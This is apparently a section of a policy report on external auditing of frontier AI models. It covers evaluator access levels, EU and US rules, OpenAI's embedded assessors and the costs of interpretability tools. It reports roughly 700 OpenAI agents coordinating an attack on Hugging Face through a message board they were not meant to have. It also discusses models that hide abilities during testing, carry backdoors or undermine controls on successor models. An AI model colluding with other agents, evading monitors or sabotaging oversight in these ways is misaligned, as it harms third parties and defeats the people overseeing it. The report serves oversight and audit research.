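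AL3 is the first level that allows interpretability work. AL2 excludes even limited views of activations, so an evaluator at that level could not train a dictionary or a probe. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide AL2 access today. They reported that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

They also argue that one kind of access usually cannot replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through prompts, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Deeper access also helps little without enough time to use it. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which is enough to try existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones.

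### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start by asking how confident an audit should make its readers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a company as a whole.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about particular systems. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at how the company manages risk. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would depend progressively less on the company's word, until at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither of these two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

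Model internals are one kind of evidence in this scheme, along with training processes, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors should get deeper access at higher levels. Interpretability could help at those levels, because an auditor who can read activations does not have to rely on the company's account of what a model represents. But the misleading feature labels and unreliable lie detectors described in earlier sections would be a weak basis for ruling out deception.

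Developers who publish a model's weights cannot deceive auditors by giving them a different file from the one everyone else downloaded. Publishing weights also makes some findings last longer. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, such as when the company updates its model. Findings about a downloaded file do not expire in this way, although findings about a service that uses the file can.

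Their definition of a frontier model covers any model no more than a year behind the state of the art, which includes the best open-weight models. But an audit of Moonshot AI as a company would need Moonshot's cooperation, even if many people have the weights of its models.

### What European law requires

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, when the information a company has supplied is insufficient or when there may be a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to cover activations and interpretability, though the article mentions neither. Academics and auditors acting on their own have no such right under the article.

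The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose what it calls systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the riskiest models can comply. Companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate. It is much less specific about access, which may follow "best practice", the "state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a company could meet the minimum without giving anyone outside the company access to the model's activations.

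That reading is not official, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. The code expects companies to minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities during testing, and they suggest that access to activations could help with this. An evaluator could therefore argue that a particular risk requires access to activations, but the code does not guarantee that access.

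Signatories must also support outside evaluation after release. Charnock and colleagues report that this includes giving evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures and to the models' written reasoning. Publishing a model's weights already provides much of this access, because anyone can then run the model without filters and read its reasoning. However, the developer may not have released a version trained without refusals.

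### What American laws and promises require

American states have so far concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of these duties requires a company to let outsiders examine a model's internals or to use interpretability tools.

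Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit gives an outside organisation a reason to ask for internal access, but the auditor could also just check whether the company followed its own written procedures. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become this kind of "checkbox exercise".

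New York's revenue threshold applies whether or not a company publishes its weights, so the law would cover a large company that releases open models but could miss a small one whose models are widely used. States also have limited power to enforce their rules against a foreign developer that does little in the United States beyond putting files online.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The agreement to hire auditors does not settle what they will be allowed to see. The list leaves out Amazon and every Chinese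 developer, so it does not cover the makers of Ergo, Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it is the most likely of the three to give outsiders a close view of unreleased models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

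Regulators can block a model effectively only before its weights become public. If a foreign developer refuses to cooperate, inspecting the published weights may be the only thing a regulator can do.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Without a legal right to internal access, outsiders depend on what companies offer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, and the companies approved which confidential details the public report could include.

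In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also gives the company some control over when the public learns about problems.

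On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

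Apollo Research will investigate the broadest question, whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

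METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) METR can sample from the run's checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

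Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and can run some of their own tools. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work.

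Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on interpretability. It will use its own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. This is more access than Charnock and colleagues knew of in January. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

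The assessors can publish their conclusions, but with restrictions:

- OpenAI can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo Research's terms do not let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.
- Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it some other way.
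- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Both organisations can explain publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. Readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete, although they won't see what is missing.

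### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

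Even Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This could discourage the people with the most to report from coming forward. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

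The dispute had sharpened by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If OpenAI keeps the scope this narrow, Apollo could find nothing wrong and still have little to say about OpenAI's other models.

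Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible, since OpenAI promised less in the Accord than Altman did.

The pilots are still an improvement on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They established that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep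 separate from one another.

In their six days on site, the investigators could study what the agents had done but could not query the main model. This meant they could not put it back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. CHIVE used such experiments to establish the causes of unexpected behaviour in open-weight models. In the new pilots, METR can run experiments on checkpoints, and Transluce has weeks instead of days. Someone investigating a similar attack by an open-weight model could run the experiments without anyone's permission, but would still need the logs to know which situation to recreate.

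### What public weights already provide

The table shows what an outsider gains from published weights by comparing each of the three access levels with what is usually available for an open-weight model.

| Level | What public weights provide | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Unlimited queries without filters; written reasoning | Checkpoints; a version without refusals; the system prompt; an outline of the training data; details of safety filters |
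| AL2 | Fine-tuning; control of sampling; token probabilities | Filter responses; tool settings; the developer's test methods |
| AL3 | Activations; gradients; fine-tuning with any objective | Full access to filters; a breakdown of the training data; full test reports |

An outsider with public weights has nearly all the access to the model itself that AL3 requires, but lacks much of the information that AL1 requires. Cheap dictionaries help outsiders make better use of the activations, but they cannot supply a missing document or checkpoint, and outsiders cannot buy these if the developer refuses to share them.

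Timing is the other gap. Outsiders can study a downloaded model for far longer than 20 business days, but usually only after release, when their results can no longer affect the decision to publish. A developer that wanted outside scrutiny could give evaluators the weights a month before release. The usual objection about trade secrets would be much weaker because the developer was about to publish the weights anyway, although an early leak could still matter.

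Low-cost interpretability tools help outside auditors most where the law has the least power over the developer. No audit law applied to Moonshot when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, and a university could also inspect the model's activations without one. For closed models, experience with these tools helps evaluators decide what to request, such as the activations of a particular layer.

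### A few insiders or many outsiders?

The main argument for embedding a small number of assessors is that some dangers arise during a model's development and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model still in internal use might also try to corrupt its successor. Examining the weights would not show whether anyone would notice, because that depends on the company's monitors and how its staff respond to warnings.

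A small group is also easier to vet, and a company is likely to be more willing to share its secrets with six people than with six hundred. Outside evaluators with this kind of access have already produced important information. NPR mentions a November 2026 METR report that led to calls for new regulation. The report covered how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development.

But a company that admits only a few assessors has a lot of influence over them. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. An organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an oversight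 body for auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

Outsiders with public weights do not need any of these arrangements to stay independent of the developer. They can choose an awkward question, publish an unfavourable answer, and invite others to check it. Such checks matter especially for dictionaries, because their features vary between training runs. More researchers will also think of more things to look for, as the studies of partisan signals and risky tool calls suggest.

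More investigators also produce more false alarms. If hundreds of groups publish lists of suspicious features, regulators will need a way to decide which to take seriously. A standard format for evidence would help, and so would requiring a second group to repeat an experiment before anyone acts on its result.

Investigations of closed models, or of dangers during training, need people inside the company, and their access should be much wider than OpenAI has allowed so far. For an open-weight model already in wide use, many outsiders can do more than a small team, and the developer has no good reason to limit them. Some investigations need both insiders and outsiders. An outsider might find that a model replies in the wrong language and suspect faulty training examples, but only someone with access to the training data could confirm the cause.

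### What public money could add

Running Kimi K3 for 20 eight-hour days, the working time the European code treats as appropriate, would cost about $18,000 at the prices given earlier. A research council could easily afford this, but many academics could not. California's SB 53 also created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers share large models, so another option is to pay it to host the newest ones.

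Shared dictionaries would also prevent much duplicated work. Goodfire's harvest of one layer of Kimi K2 took 480 GPU-hours. Training dictionaries of 131,072 features each at all 61 of the model's layers would take nearly 11 times as many operations as that harvest. At the same GPU speed, the whole set would need about 5,600 GPU-hours, or $26,000. This estimate doesn't account for staff, failed runs or the difficulty of training so many dictionaries at once, but even several times that amount would be a modest research grant.

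Labels would cost far more. Labelling and testing all of the set's roughly 8 million features would cost about $740,000, at a rate of $50 for 540 features. A public body could start with the features that respond to texts about dangerous or sensitive subjects, then let users pay to have others labelled as they need them. It would also have to publish the training text and code, so that auditors could check the dictionaries without having to trust another institution.

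Dictionaries may not be the best use of the money, since varied prompts and simple probes have often done better. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and AI companies fund a range of research on making AI systems easier to audit. It would be sensible for such a programme to pay first for shared access to large models, which every method needs, and for labelled examples of known faults. A public set of dictionaries for one very large model would then be a fairly cheap experiment, and auditing games on that model could show whether to fund a second set.
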